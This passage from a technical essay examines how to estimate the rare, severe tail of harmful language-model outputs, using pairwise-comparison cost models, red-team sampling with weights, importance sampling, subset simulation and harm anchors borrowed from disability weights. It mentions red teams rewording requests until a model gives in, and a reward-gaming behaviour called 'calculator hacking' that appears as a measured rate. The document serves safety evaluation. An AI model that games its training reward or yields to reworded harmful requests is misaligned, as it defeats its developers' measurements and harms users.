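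That result counts against both links, but something other than the links may explain it. Makur and Singh kept track of which answer appeared first, and no model with one score per chatbot allows for an effect of position. The test also has little power in the tail. It needs repeated judgements of the same pair, its theory excludes shares too close to 0 or 1, and it weights all differences in probability equally. A link that predicts 99.95% where the truth is 99.7% adds almost nothing to the total, although the inferred gap may be badly wrong.

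A developer could also use a *semiparametric* method, which estimates the scores without requiring a choice of link function. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares one such method with Bradley–Terry in simulations. When the judges' errors were not standard logistic, the semiparametric method had almost no bias in some settings where the bias of one Bradley–Terry score exceeded 0.16. Bradley–Terry usually did better when the errors were standard logistic. Part of the 0.16 bias is probably harmless, because one of the nonstandard error distributions was logistic with a different spread, which changes only the unit of the scores.

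Kallus lets the link be any non-decreasing curve and fits it together with the language model. This suits training, where the unit of the scores and the constant for each prompt don't matter. It helps less with estimating a tail, because the best-fitting curve is flat at 100% above the largest score gap at which any judge chose the lower-scored item, so stretching the highest scores further doesn't worsen the fit.

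It may also be that no link is right. In a 1997 experimental paper that Shah and colleagues quote, Ballinger and a co-author found that every parametric curve they tried was "soundly rejected" by their data, though a weaker condition on the order of the items usually held. A developer who reports a tail estimate from one link should at least refit the scores with the other two and report how much the estimate changes.

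### Saturation

Even if the logistic link is correct and every judge is careful, large gaps are very hard to measure because nearly all judges give the same answer. If n judges compare a pair, the variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n. The slope of the logistic curve, which is the rate at which the expected share p changes with the gap, is p(1 − p). The information in one comparison is the squared slope divided by the variance for one judge, which is also p(1 − p).

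The information from one comparison is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. One comparison between evenly matched outputs therefore gives as much information as about 5,500 comparisons at a gap of 10.

To see what this costs, write q₀ for the share of dissenters at the smaller of two gaps and q₁ for the share at the larger. The number of repeats that separates them, at 5% significance and 80% power, is

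n = [1.96·√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84·√(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₀ − q₁)²

Telling a gap of 1 from a gap of 2 takes about 60 repeats. For gaps of 5 and 6, where 0.67% and 0.25% of judges dissent, the formula gives about 2,300, and for gaps of 10 and 11 it gives about 336,000. In both of these last cases, the developer needs enough repeats to collect about 15 dissenting votes at the smaller gap and about 6 at the larger. Each extra unit of gap makes dissent 2.7 times rarer, so the experiment must be 2.7 times larger.

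The estimate is also unstable when few judges dissent. If one of 1,000 judges dissents, the estimated logistic gap is 6.91, and if two do, it is 6.21. The same change halves the Cauchy gap, from 318 to 159. If none of the 1,000 dissents, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the logistic gap is at least 5.8, but can't give an upper limit.

Fang and colleagues state the general condition for finite best-fitting scores, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Such scores exist only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. If judges unanimously rank a few catastrophic outputs above all the others, this condition fails and the estimated distance between those outputs and the rest is infinite. A prior or a penalty on large scores makes the distance finite but also largely determines its size.

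The same difficulty appears in the theory of how accurately comparisons can determine scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies the minimax error, which is the worst-case error of the best possible method, for d items and n comparisons. If the developer picks the pairs well, the summed squared error of the scores shrinks in proportion to d²/n, so the average error depends on the number of comparisons per item. If the developer compares each item only with its neighbours in a line, the summed squared error is at least of order d³/n.

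These rates assume that every score lies between −B and B, so the gap between two scores is at most 2B. The upper bound depends on B through two factors, γ and ζ, and grows at least in proportion to ζ/γ. For the logistic link, γ equals p(1 − p) at the largest permitted gap, and ζ equals 0.25/γ. Increasing the largest gap from 5 to 10 cuts γ from 0.0066 to 0.000045 and raises ζ from 38 to 5,500, so ζ/γ grows about 21,000-fold.

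This doesn't prove that the error grows that fast. The lower bound has ζ in the denominator, so the two bounds move apart as the gaps widen and are close only when B is fixed. Shah and colleagues also prove that without any limit B, the worst-case expected error is infinite for every method and every n. The item with the higher score always has at least a one in 2ⁿ chance of winning every comparison, and a method that sees such data must return the same answer whether the true gaps are 5 or 5 million.

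They also show that comparisons and numerical ratings have the same error rates apart from constant factors, but the constants for comparisons depend on B, so asking for comparisons can still lose accuracy. When judges state the difference between two items as a number, the error stays finite even with no limit on the scores. That result assumes that the judge's error has the same size for every gap, which is generous, since judges will probably make larger errors when estimating larger differences.

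### Careless labels

Real judges also misread the question or click the wrong button. Suppose each label flips with probability ε, whatever the gap. The observed share is then ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which can't exceed 1 − ε in the long run. A developer who ignores the flips and applies the logistic link to the observed share can't get a gap above

log((1 − ε)/ε)

The ceiling is 4.6 if 1% of labels flip and 2.9 if 5% do. With 5% flips, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.89, a true gap of 5 looks like 2.82, and a true gap of 10 looks like 2.94. Ordinary gaps shrink only slightly, while the largest shrink by more than two thirds, so careless labels make a score tail look shorter than it is. The ceiling applies to pairs that judges compare directly, and the gaps along a chain of intermediate items can add up to more.

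The usual summary of accuracy can hide this compression. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests in which 10% to 40% of judgements flipped at random, and compared several ways of choosing which sounds to pair. The ceiling is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.4 at 40%. Before calculating the average error, they fitted an S-shaped curve to align the estimated scores with the true ones. That is reasonable for comparing procedures, but it can remove the kind of compression that matters for a tail, and nobody measuring real harm has true scores to align with.

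A developer can model the flips by using ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d) as the link. If ε is right, this removes the ceiling, and with enough data the estimates converge to the true gaps. It doesn't recover the information lost to the flips, because genuine dissenters, already rare at large gaps, are mixed with a much larger number of accidental ones. The table gives the repeats needed when the developer knows the flip rate exactly.

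| Gaps to separate | No flips | 1% flips | 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 and 6 | 2,300 | 6,900 | 28,000 |
| 10 and 11 | 336,000 | 99 million | 560 million |

The developer also has to estimate the flip rate, and small errors in it have large effects. Suppose 94.9% of judges call A worse. If the assumed flip rate is 4.9%, the estimated gap is 6.1. At 5.0% it is 6.8, and at 5.1% it is infinite. There is also little reason to think the rate is the same for every pair, since a tired annotator may skim a long technical answer but read a short insult carefully.

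### One judgement per pair

The calculations so far assume that many people judge the same pair. Developers who train neural cost models usually spend their budget on covering more pairs instead, and collect only one judgement for most of them. The observed share for such a pair is 100%, and the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so something other than the judgements has to limit the gap.

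One candidate is the penalty on large scores. Dai and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01. With that weight, and with both scores penalized, the total loss for an isolated pair is lowest when the scores are about 3.4 apart. For the same two responses and the same judgement, the gap would be 5.2 with a weight of 0.001 and 7.2 with a weight of 0.0001.

Without a penalty, the gap depends on when training stops. The slope of the loss at a large gap d is roughly e^(−d), so under plain gradient descent the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap. Developers normally choose the stopping point by accuracy on held-out pairs, and that accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap.

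The network computes every score from the text, so the gap between two outputs' scores also depends on comparisons of similar texts. Disagreement about those texts can keep the gap small, and agreement can widen it. This may work well for ordinary insults, since there are thousands of them and judges disagree about many. But the training texts closest to a rare and catastrophic output may share its vocabulary without sharing its consequences. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports an error in the bulk of the distribution, where the cost model from *Safe RLHF* gave a refusal an unsafe score of 0.70, apparently because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

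Large gaps in a neural cost model's scores therefore come mostly from the training settings. A simple check is to train the model several times with different penalties and stopping points and see whether the tail of the scores keeps its shape. If the shape changes, the judgements didn't determine it, though a stable shape could still be wrong.

### Whether comparisons overwhelm the safety labels

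*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes such errors to the imbalance between comparisons and safety labels, which it says can push a safe response's cost above zero. If so, the cost scale would be unreliable at its zero point as well as at its upper end.

The argument rests on a small calculation in which one safe response has a score of −0.9 and judges consistently call a second safe response worse. It weighs all K(K − 1)/2 comparisons among K responses against K safety labels for the second response. At K = 5, the two balance when the second response's score is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

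In the loss of Dai and colleagues, however, the labels count again in every pair, so the second response settles at −0.45, half the score of the first, however many comparisons the developer adds. More generally, if scores are free to move and the labels are consistent, this loss can't leave a safe response above zero. If the highest-scoring safe response were above zero, each comparison with another safe response would push it up with a force of at most one half, while the accompanying label would push it down with a force of more than one half. Comparisons with unsafe responses would push it down too.

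A second calculation in the same paper has a different fault. It correctly gives a safe response a lower cost (−0.916) than an unsafe one (2.609), and reports losses of 11.736 for plain Bradley–Terry and 12.212 for the *Safe RLHF* version. The paper presents these high values as evidence that the loss penalizes a model for being right. But the calculation treats the safe response as the winner, the reverse of the *Safe RLHF* convention. Even with the roles reversed, the printed formulas give 3.55 and 3.96. With the original roles, they give 0.03 and 0.44, which are small, as they should be, so the example doesn't support the critique.

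The paper's experiments are harder to dismiss. On 1,000 responses from the *Safe RLHF* language model, the *Safe RLHF* cost model marked only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. The cost model did much better on Dai and colleagues' own test data, where 85% to 96% of its signs were correct. The prompts were different and included many deliberate attempts to get around safety training, and the labelling rules also differed. A neural network can't adjust each response's score independently, so the pairwise term could still cause some errors through features that similar texts share. But sensitivity to alarming words would produce the same errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

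The proposed replacement drops comparisons and trains a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. It matched the experts much better, marking 786 of the same responses as safe, of which the experts confirmed 714. But it is worse than comparisons for studying the tail. The paper acknowledges that a binary label doesn't capture degrees of harm, and the classifier's output always lies between 0 and 1, so a slur and a nerve agent recipe can both score 0.99.

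## Collecting comparisons that include rare and severe outputs

A better link function or more repeats can only help with outputs in the dataset, and random sampling leaves out most of the severe ones. Suppose one output in 10,000 is severe and a developer collects 100,000 pairs of independently drawn outputs. About 20 of the 200,000 outputs will be severe. The chance that both outputs in a pair are severe is one in 100 million, so the expected number of such pairs is 0.001. Every severe output is therefore almost certainly paired with an ordinary one. Nearly all judges will call the severe output worse, so the comparisons don't show which severe outputs are worse than others.

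Drawing both responses from the same prompt helps a little in finding pairs with two severe responses, because severe outputs cluster on certain prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 gets a severe response 10% of the time and the others never do, the overall rate is still one in 10,000, but 100,000 same-prompt pairs will contain about one with two severe responses. Both responses in that pair answer the same dangerous request, so comparing them doesn't help rank different kinds of severe harm.

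These rates are realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which occurred at a severe level in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users' own ratings would be a poor way to find such cases, because in separate feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

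Safety training makes the shortage of bad outputs worse. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a model produces low-reward outputs less often as training proceeds. A developer who collects fresh comparisons from each new version will therefore find fewer bad outputs each time.

### Red-team prompts and their weights

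Developers can find more severe outputs by using red teams, people who search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Suppose the kinds of prompts a red team identifies as risky make up 0.1% of real traffic, and a developer draws half of a 10,000-output sample from them. If 500 of the 5,000 outputs from risky prompts are severe and none of the others are, the developer has 500 severe outputs to compare with each other. But 5% of the sample is then severe, far above the rate in real use.

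To recover that rate, the developer has to weight each output by its group's share of traffic divided by that group's share of the sample. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for risky prompts and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for the rest. The weighted rate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 10,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 500 times too high.

The weights also make the estimate fragile, because one severe output from an ordinary prompt would count as much as 999 from risky prompts. Finding none among 5,000 outputs from ordinary prompts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 6 in 10,000 on those prompts. The overall rate would then be about seven times the estimate.

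In principle, the developer can fit the scores without weights. The Bradley–Terry model describes what judges choose once they see a pair, so if the model is correct, the developer can pick the pairs freely without biasing the scores. The developer needs the weights to turn the scores into an exceedance probability, a quantile or a CVaR.

Many red-team prompts have no known weight. If someone keeps rewording a request until the model gives in, nobody can say how often real users would type the final version. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predictions based on a representative sample of real conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on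 prompts selected because they had caused misbehaviour before.

Representative samples can also underestimate or miss rare outputs. For "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, mainly because their simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use. They also set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, so detecting much rarer misbehaviour requires a different method.

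### Importance sampling

According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimating a probability of one in 100,000 reliably may take on the order of a million direct samples. Importance sampling can reduce this number if the developer can compute the probability of each response. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under study gives response x to a certain prompt, and q(x) the probability that a second, less safe model does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

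P(harmful) = Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x)

The last sum is an average over the second model's responses, with each harmful one weighted by p(x)/q(x). The developer can therefore draw k responses from the second model and use the estimate

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the second model responds harmfully half the time, and each harmful response is exactly 5,000 times as likely under it as under the first. About 250 of 500 samples from the second model will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate of the first model's harm rate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4.5% of its value. Direct sampling from the first model would need about five million responses to match that precision.

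Real savings are much smaller because the ratio p(x)/q(x) varies from one response to another. The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is, but it can still be too low in most runs and far too high in a few. This happens when the second model rarely produces a kind of harm that the first model does produce.

Rico Angell and colleagues tested the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight models 313 openly harmful queries, with no added tricks to get around safety training. For each query, they first collected one response by choosing the most probable word at each step, then sampled 10,000 responses at random. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the lowest of the five. Importance sampling matched direct sampling's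 estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The judge was itself a language model, and the share of queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 is very sensitive to its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge raises false alarms less often. If its false-alarm rate were the same for every model, it could not exceed about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to explain Llama's 74%.

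The lowest estimates are harder to trust. Angell and colleagues checked their method against direct sampling, but left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response. One of their published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible direct sample could confirm. The estimates also vary greatly with a query's wording. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. An estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to how often harm will occur in use.

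### Subset simulation

Another approach reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly strict events, each contained in the one before, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

A probability of one in 10,000 can thus become a product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. This is subset simulation, which Eshra and colleagues used to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. In their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, it worked as follows:

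1. They drew 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and kept the 100 with the longest responses, which set a first threshold of 878 tokens (word pieces).
2. From those 100 they generated 900 more samples with a Markov chain, a random walk that in this case rejects any step whose response falls below the threshold. The longest tenth of the new set gave a second threshold of 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the process and got a third threshold of 8,118 tokens.
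4. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. It took 3,700 responses, and the same number of direct samples would have contained only one or two that long. Eshra and colleagues compared subset simulation with direct sampling in four other cases. In each case, the average of five subset simulation runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

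*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a closely related method, adaptive multilevel splitting. The adapted version works on a model's internal activations instead of its text, because text can't change in arbitrarily small steps.

Subset simulation needs a measure that rises gradually. If a judge gives 99% of responses a zero, the cutoff for the top tenth is also zero, so the threshold can't rise. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias their estimates even when the measure is response length. A cost model's score has few ties, so it could serve as the measure. The simulation would then estimate the probability that the score exceeds a given value.

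Importance sampling and subset simulation both count how often outputs cross a threshold, but they don't measure severity. In the study by Angell and colleagues, a judge scored how fully each response helped with the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold was 0.75. Complete answers to a petty request and to a request for a weapon can both score 1. These methods do give developers rare outputs with known weights, which people can then compare.

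### A chain of comparisons

A comparison design for the tail should include many severe outputs, along with their weights, and judges should compare outputs across prompts. Without cross-prompt comparisons, each prompt's scores include a different unknown constant, so scores from different prompts can't be compared. The design also has to connect severe outputs to ordinary ones without relying on pairs on which all judges agree.

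Suppose a developer wants to measure the distance in harmfulness between a mild insult and advice that could kill many people, and finds four outputs of intermediate harmfulness to form a chain of five steps. If 80% of judges call the next output worse at each step, each step has odds of 4 to 1 and a logistic gap of 1.39. The whole chain then has odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and a gap of 6.93.

With 200 judges per step, or 1,000 in all, each step has a standard error of 1/√(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.18. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the total is √5 × 0.18, or 0.40. If all 1,000 judges instead compared the two ends directly, about one would be expected to dissent. There would be a 38% chance that none did, in which case there would be no finite estimate. Matching the precision of the chain would take about 6,600 direct judgements.

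Systematic errors accumulate faster than random ones. Suppose 5% of labels flip and the developer doesn't know it. Each 80% majority then looks like 77%, each step is 0.18 too short, and the total is 6.04 instead of 6.93. Adding judges would reduce the random error but not this one. The direct comparison would still be much further off, with an estimate of 2.9.

Even modest errors in the score can produce large errors in the harm estimate. If κ = 0.63, as in the earlier example where 75% of judges recognize a doubling of harm, the top of the chain does 79 times as much harm as the bottom. The random error alone gives a 95% interval of 49 to 129 times, and the flipped labels would reduce the estimate to 45 times.

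Estimating the gap between two outputs through a chain of equal steps also depends less on the link function. Because gaps add, five comparisons that each have an 80% majority span five 80% steps under any link, whereas the gap inferred from a single direct comparison with a 99.9% majority varies widely between links.

The main danger is that judges, like the car buyers in the earlier example, change their criterion from one step to the next. The sum of the steps would then have no clear meaning. Comparing outputs two steps apart partly checks for this, since the logistic link predicts a majority of 94% for those comparisons. It is also safer to connect the severe outputs to the rest through several chains, because an error in a single chain would shift all the severe outputs together.

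Some intermediate outputs may not exist in the sample, and the developer may have to write them. Written outputs can connect the scale, but they must have a weight of zero in any estimate of frequency. For the sampled outputs, with weights wᵢ and scores Sᵢ, the share of real outputs above a score s is

(sum of wᵢ over outputs with Sᵢ > s) / (sum of all wᵢ)

Zhao and colleagues use weights normalized in this way to sample low-reward outputs and note that the resulting estimates are biased. The bias shrinks as the sample grows.

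### Severity grades

Annotators can also grade the severity of each output while they compare it with others. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor to BeaverTails, includes such grades for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with harm rated minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm causes slight discomfort and requires no outside help. Moderate harm may injure or kill individuals and requires a government or professional response. Severe harm affects whole groups, may involve large-scale casualties, and requires national or international resources.

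Because the same definitions apply to every prompt, grades help put responses to different prompts on one scale. The safe/unsafe label fixes one boundary at a cost of zero, and three grades of harm add two more. A developer could estimate a boundary τ for each grade and model the probability that an annotator assigns at least that grade as σ(C − τ), where C is the cost score. But Ji and colleagues used the severity grades to train a separate classifier, and the published loss for their cost model uses the safe/unsafe labels but not the grades.

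The grades don't show how common severe harm is, because Ji and colleagues had language models write prompts for all three levels. It would also be hard to estimate this with their classifier, which found 64% of the severe cases in their test data and wrongly flagged 2.65% of the others. If one output in 10,000 is severe and the error rates stay the same, 10,000 outputs would produce about 265 false alarms and, on average, 0.64 correct detections. False alarms may be rarer in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline cases, but they would have to be several hundred times rarer before most flagged outputs were severe.

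In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade harmfulness on OpenAI's four-level scale, which combines severity with likelihood. The levels are negligible, low, moderate and high. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking were moderate or high, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. This is good evidence that the newer model's failures look less harmful to the grader.

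This grading is weaker evidence about the tail, because the definitions of the grades conflict there. A response is graded "negligible" if the worst case is mild or if harm is extremely unlikely. It is graded "high" if the worst case is grave or if at least moderate harm is very likely. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a pandemic fits both definitions. Even without this conflict, a tail estimate needs probability and severity separately, and a single grade can't distinguish a probable moderate harm from an improbable disaster.

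Yuan and colleagues also had people rate each response's safety from 0 to 3 and choose between pairs of responses. This shows that collecting ratings and comparisons together is practical. But people chose based on helpfulness and on the overall balance between helpfulness and safety, so nobody compared two unsafe responses for harm alone.

A reward model can also be trained to account for severity without new human labels. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, had a language model list the violations within each category of harm, order them by severity, and write stricter and more lenient guidelines, with the most lenient forbidding only the worst violations. The same response under two guidelines makes a training pair. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair of guidelines only if they were statistically confident that at least 95%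 of the responses unsafe under the lenient one were also unsafe under the strict one.

Adding these pairs raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.2% on test pairs built in the same way, and from 66.1% to 76.6% on human comparisons from *Safe RLHF*. The second result is more convincing, since a model could do well on the first by learning the quirks of the guideline writer. However, both results measure only whether the model ranks the outputs in each pair correctly. The loss uses the same margin for every pair, whether the guidelines differ over a minor injury or a mass killing.

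The top grade in each of these scales has no upper limit. In Ji and colleagues' examples, "severe" covers both a leak of millions of personal records and the release of a virus that causes a global pandemic. Suppose severe harm begins at some amount u and follows a Pareto distribution above it. If ξ is 0.2, the average severe output does 1.25u of harm, and one in 1,000 does more than 4u. If ξ is 0.9, the average is 10u, and one in 1,000 does more than 500u. Two systems that differ in this way could have the same share of outputs in every grade.

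Comparisons are therefore most useful within the top grade, where judges are more likely to disagree. Comparing each of the 500 severe outputs in the red-team sample with ten of the others would take 2,500 pairs. That is a fortieth of the 100,000 random pairs, which almost certainly included no pair of severe outputs.

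## Tying scores to a scale of real harm

A developer with good comparisons among severe outputs still lacks the harm function g, which turns a score into deaths or dollars. Health statisticians faced a similar problem when comparing diseases that kill with diseases that disable. They needed a number for how bad it is to live with deafness or migraine, and in the best-known studies they now get such numbers mainly from pairwise comparisons.

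### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) studies measure health loss in disability-adjusted life years. One unit is a year of healthy life lost to early death or poor health. Calculating the loss from poor health requires a disability weight, a number between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). With a weight of 0.05, 20 years with a condition count the same as one year lost to early death.

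For the 2010 study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, estimated weights for 220 health states:

1. They wrote a short description of each state in everyday language, with help from disease experts.
2. They showed 30,230 people descriptions of two hypothetical individuals at a time and asked which one was healthier. This produced 379,492 usable answers.
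3. They fitted a comparison model with the probit link, which gave each state a coefficient in arbitrary units, much like a score.
4. They asked some respondents population health equivalence questions. One health programme saves 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, another saves a larger number from a condition that is not fatal, and the respondent says which does more good. Someone who finds 1,000 deaths and 5,000 cases equally worth preventing gives the condition a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.
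5. The equivalence answers gave rough weights for 30 states. Salomon and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the coefficients to the logits of those weights, log(w/(1 − w)), and used it to convert all 220 coefficients.

The last step supplies the missing function. If s is a state's coefficient, its weight is roughly

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·s)))

The comparisons determine s, and the equivalence questions determine a and b. Salomon and colleagues assumed the shape of the curve based on the distribution of weights in earlier data.

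The weights ran from 0.003 for a treated fracture to 0.756 for acute schizophrenia. Coefficients from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This is good evidence that people in very different places judge the relative healthiness of these states similarly. It provides little evidence about the anchoring, because the equivalence questions appeared in only one version of a web survey, and 93% of that survey's respondents had a higher education.

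Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated the procedure with members of the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The comparisons worked well again, but the equivalence questions did not. In these questions, the second programme helped between 1,500 and 10,000 people. For a condition with a weight of 0.2, preventing 1,500 cases is worth 300 deaths and preventing 10,000 is worth 2,000. Most people should therefore reject the second programme at the low number and choose it at the high one. The share who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues note that this pattern would appear if many people answered at random.

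They therefore borrowed the scale by fitting a flexible curve between their own coefficients and the GBD 2010 weights. After this, 82% of the shared states had weights within the GBD study's uncertainty intervals. The borrowed scale accounts for part of this agreement, so the result is not a fully independent replication. The European data also contain no usable judgement of how any condition compares with death.

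*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) surveyed 3,994 Dutch people and used the scale from a 2013 update of the GBD weights. The rank order of the 140 shared health states was close to the European one, with a correlation of 0.94, but 54% of the Dutch weights fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. Two sets of weights can therefore have a high rank correlation and still differ substantially in size.

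### Anchors among the compared items

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to avoid equivalence questions by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared. They then turned the probit coefficients into predicted probabilities and rescaled these so that full health got 0 and being dead got 1.

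The resulting weights correlated at 0.80 with those of GBD 2010 but were much larger. Only 30% were below 0.4, compared with 85.5% in the GBD study. Mild hearing loss got 0.138, about 28 times its GBD weight of 0.005. Even a description of someone with no problems in five areas of health got 0.116, although Ock and colleagues point out that an established Korean valuation has a similar offset. Two anchors fix only the ends of a scale, so the values between them depend on the assumed curve.

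Ock and colleagues also tried other methods on Korean respondents. The share of weights below 0.4 was 98.6% when they anchored the weights with equivalence questions, 22.3% when people placed health states on a scale from 0 to 100, and 85.0% when people chose between living in a health state and gambling on a cure or death. Ock and colleagues preferred the model that used only comparisons, partly because it spread the weights most evenly between 0 and 1. That is a weak reason, since nobody knows whether real health losses are evenly spread.

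Weights from earlier methods differed just as much. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 studies and found weights for severe depression from 0.147 to 0.83. Paraplegia had a weight of 0.725 in the 1996 GBD study, but in the 2010 study its weight was 0.440 if untreated and 0.047 if treated.

### Harms larger than one death

A disability weight describes one person's condition, and epidemiologists count the people separately. Suppose an incident kills two people who would each have lived 40 more years, and leaves 100 others living for five years with a condition weighted at 0.1. The total loss is 80 + 50 = 130 life years. A developer can use the same arithmetic to measure deaths and injuries in one unit. But the number of people an AI output will hurt is often the largest unknown, and a weight between 0 and 1 does not include it.

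The curve used for disability weights also can't describe harm to thousands of people, because it never rises above 1. If the scores have an exponential tail with rate λ, converting them with this curve gives a negative tail index, −b/λ, which means that harm has an upper limit. A developer who copied the GBD procedure would therefore impose this limit before looking at any disaster.

The idea of an anchor still works if the curve can keep rising. Suppose a developer places three outcomes among the compared items, with known harms of 1, 10 and 100 deaths, and they get scores of 0, 2 and 4. These points lie exactly on the line

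log H = κ·S, with κ = log(100)/4 = 1.15

At a score of 8, the line predicts e^(1.15 × 8), or about 10,000 deaths. If the true slope is 0.2 higher or lower, the prediction changes by a factor of e^(0.2 × 8), or about five, to roughly 50,000 or 2,000 deaths. The same error can change the mean even more. If the scores have an exponential tail with λ = 1, a slope of 0.95 gives a mean harm of about 20 deaths, and a slope of 1.15 gives an infinite mean.

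A slope error of 0.2 is easy to make. If the standard error of each anchor's harm is a factor of about 1.8, the standard error of the slope is 0.2. The height of the line is uncertain too, and together these errors give a 95% interval of about 870 to 115,000 deaths at a score of 8. Adding an anchor at a score of 8, with the same precision as the others, would narrow the interval to between 3,600 and 27,000 deaths. Even if the standard error of the new anchor's harm were a factor of three, the interval would narrow to between 2,000 and 50,000.

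The straight line is itself an assumption. The curve

log₁₀ H = S/2 + 0.005·S·(S − 2)·(S − 4)

passes through the same three anchors. Between them it differs from the line's predictions by less than 4%, but at a score of 8 it predicts 91,000 deaths. More anchors between 0 and 4 would hardly help to tell the two apart, so a developer should put most of the effort into finding anchors near the top of the scale.

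### Whether people can judge the upper anchors

Two classic laws in psychophysics relate the strength of a sensation to the strength of the stimulus that causes it. Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a weight only if it is a large enough percentage of the original. In 1860 Gustav Fechner treated every just noticeable change as an equal step in sensation, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens objected that equally noticeable steps need not feel equally large. He asked people to rate their sensations with numbers, and the numbers grew as a power of the stimulus, with an exponent that depended on the kind of sensation.

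If a score measures how severe an outcome feels, running each law backwards gives a harm function:

- Fechner: S = k·log H, so H = e^(S/k).
- Stevens: S = c·H^a, so H = (S/c)^(1/a).

Both curves can pass through 10 deaths at a score of 2 and 100 at a score of 4. They then separate quickly:

| Score | Deaths under Fechner's law | Deaths under Stevens's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
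| 8 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

The Stevens curve gives zero harm instead of one death at a score of 0, a difference that might be hard to notice in real data. The two laws also imply different kinds of tail. If scores have an exponential tail, Fechner's law gives harm a power-law tail with ξ = 1/(kλ), and mean harm may be infinite. Stevens's law gives ξ = 0 and a finite mean for any exponent a above zero, though the tail is still heavier than exponential if a is below 1.

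Scores from comparisons resemble Fechner's just-noticeable differences, because both depend on how often people can tell two things apart. An exponential function is therefore a sensible first guess for converting these scores to harm, while Stevens's law suits direct ratings better. But both laws apply only if an outcome keeps feeling worse as the number of deaths rises, and the evidence for that is poor.

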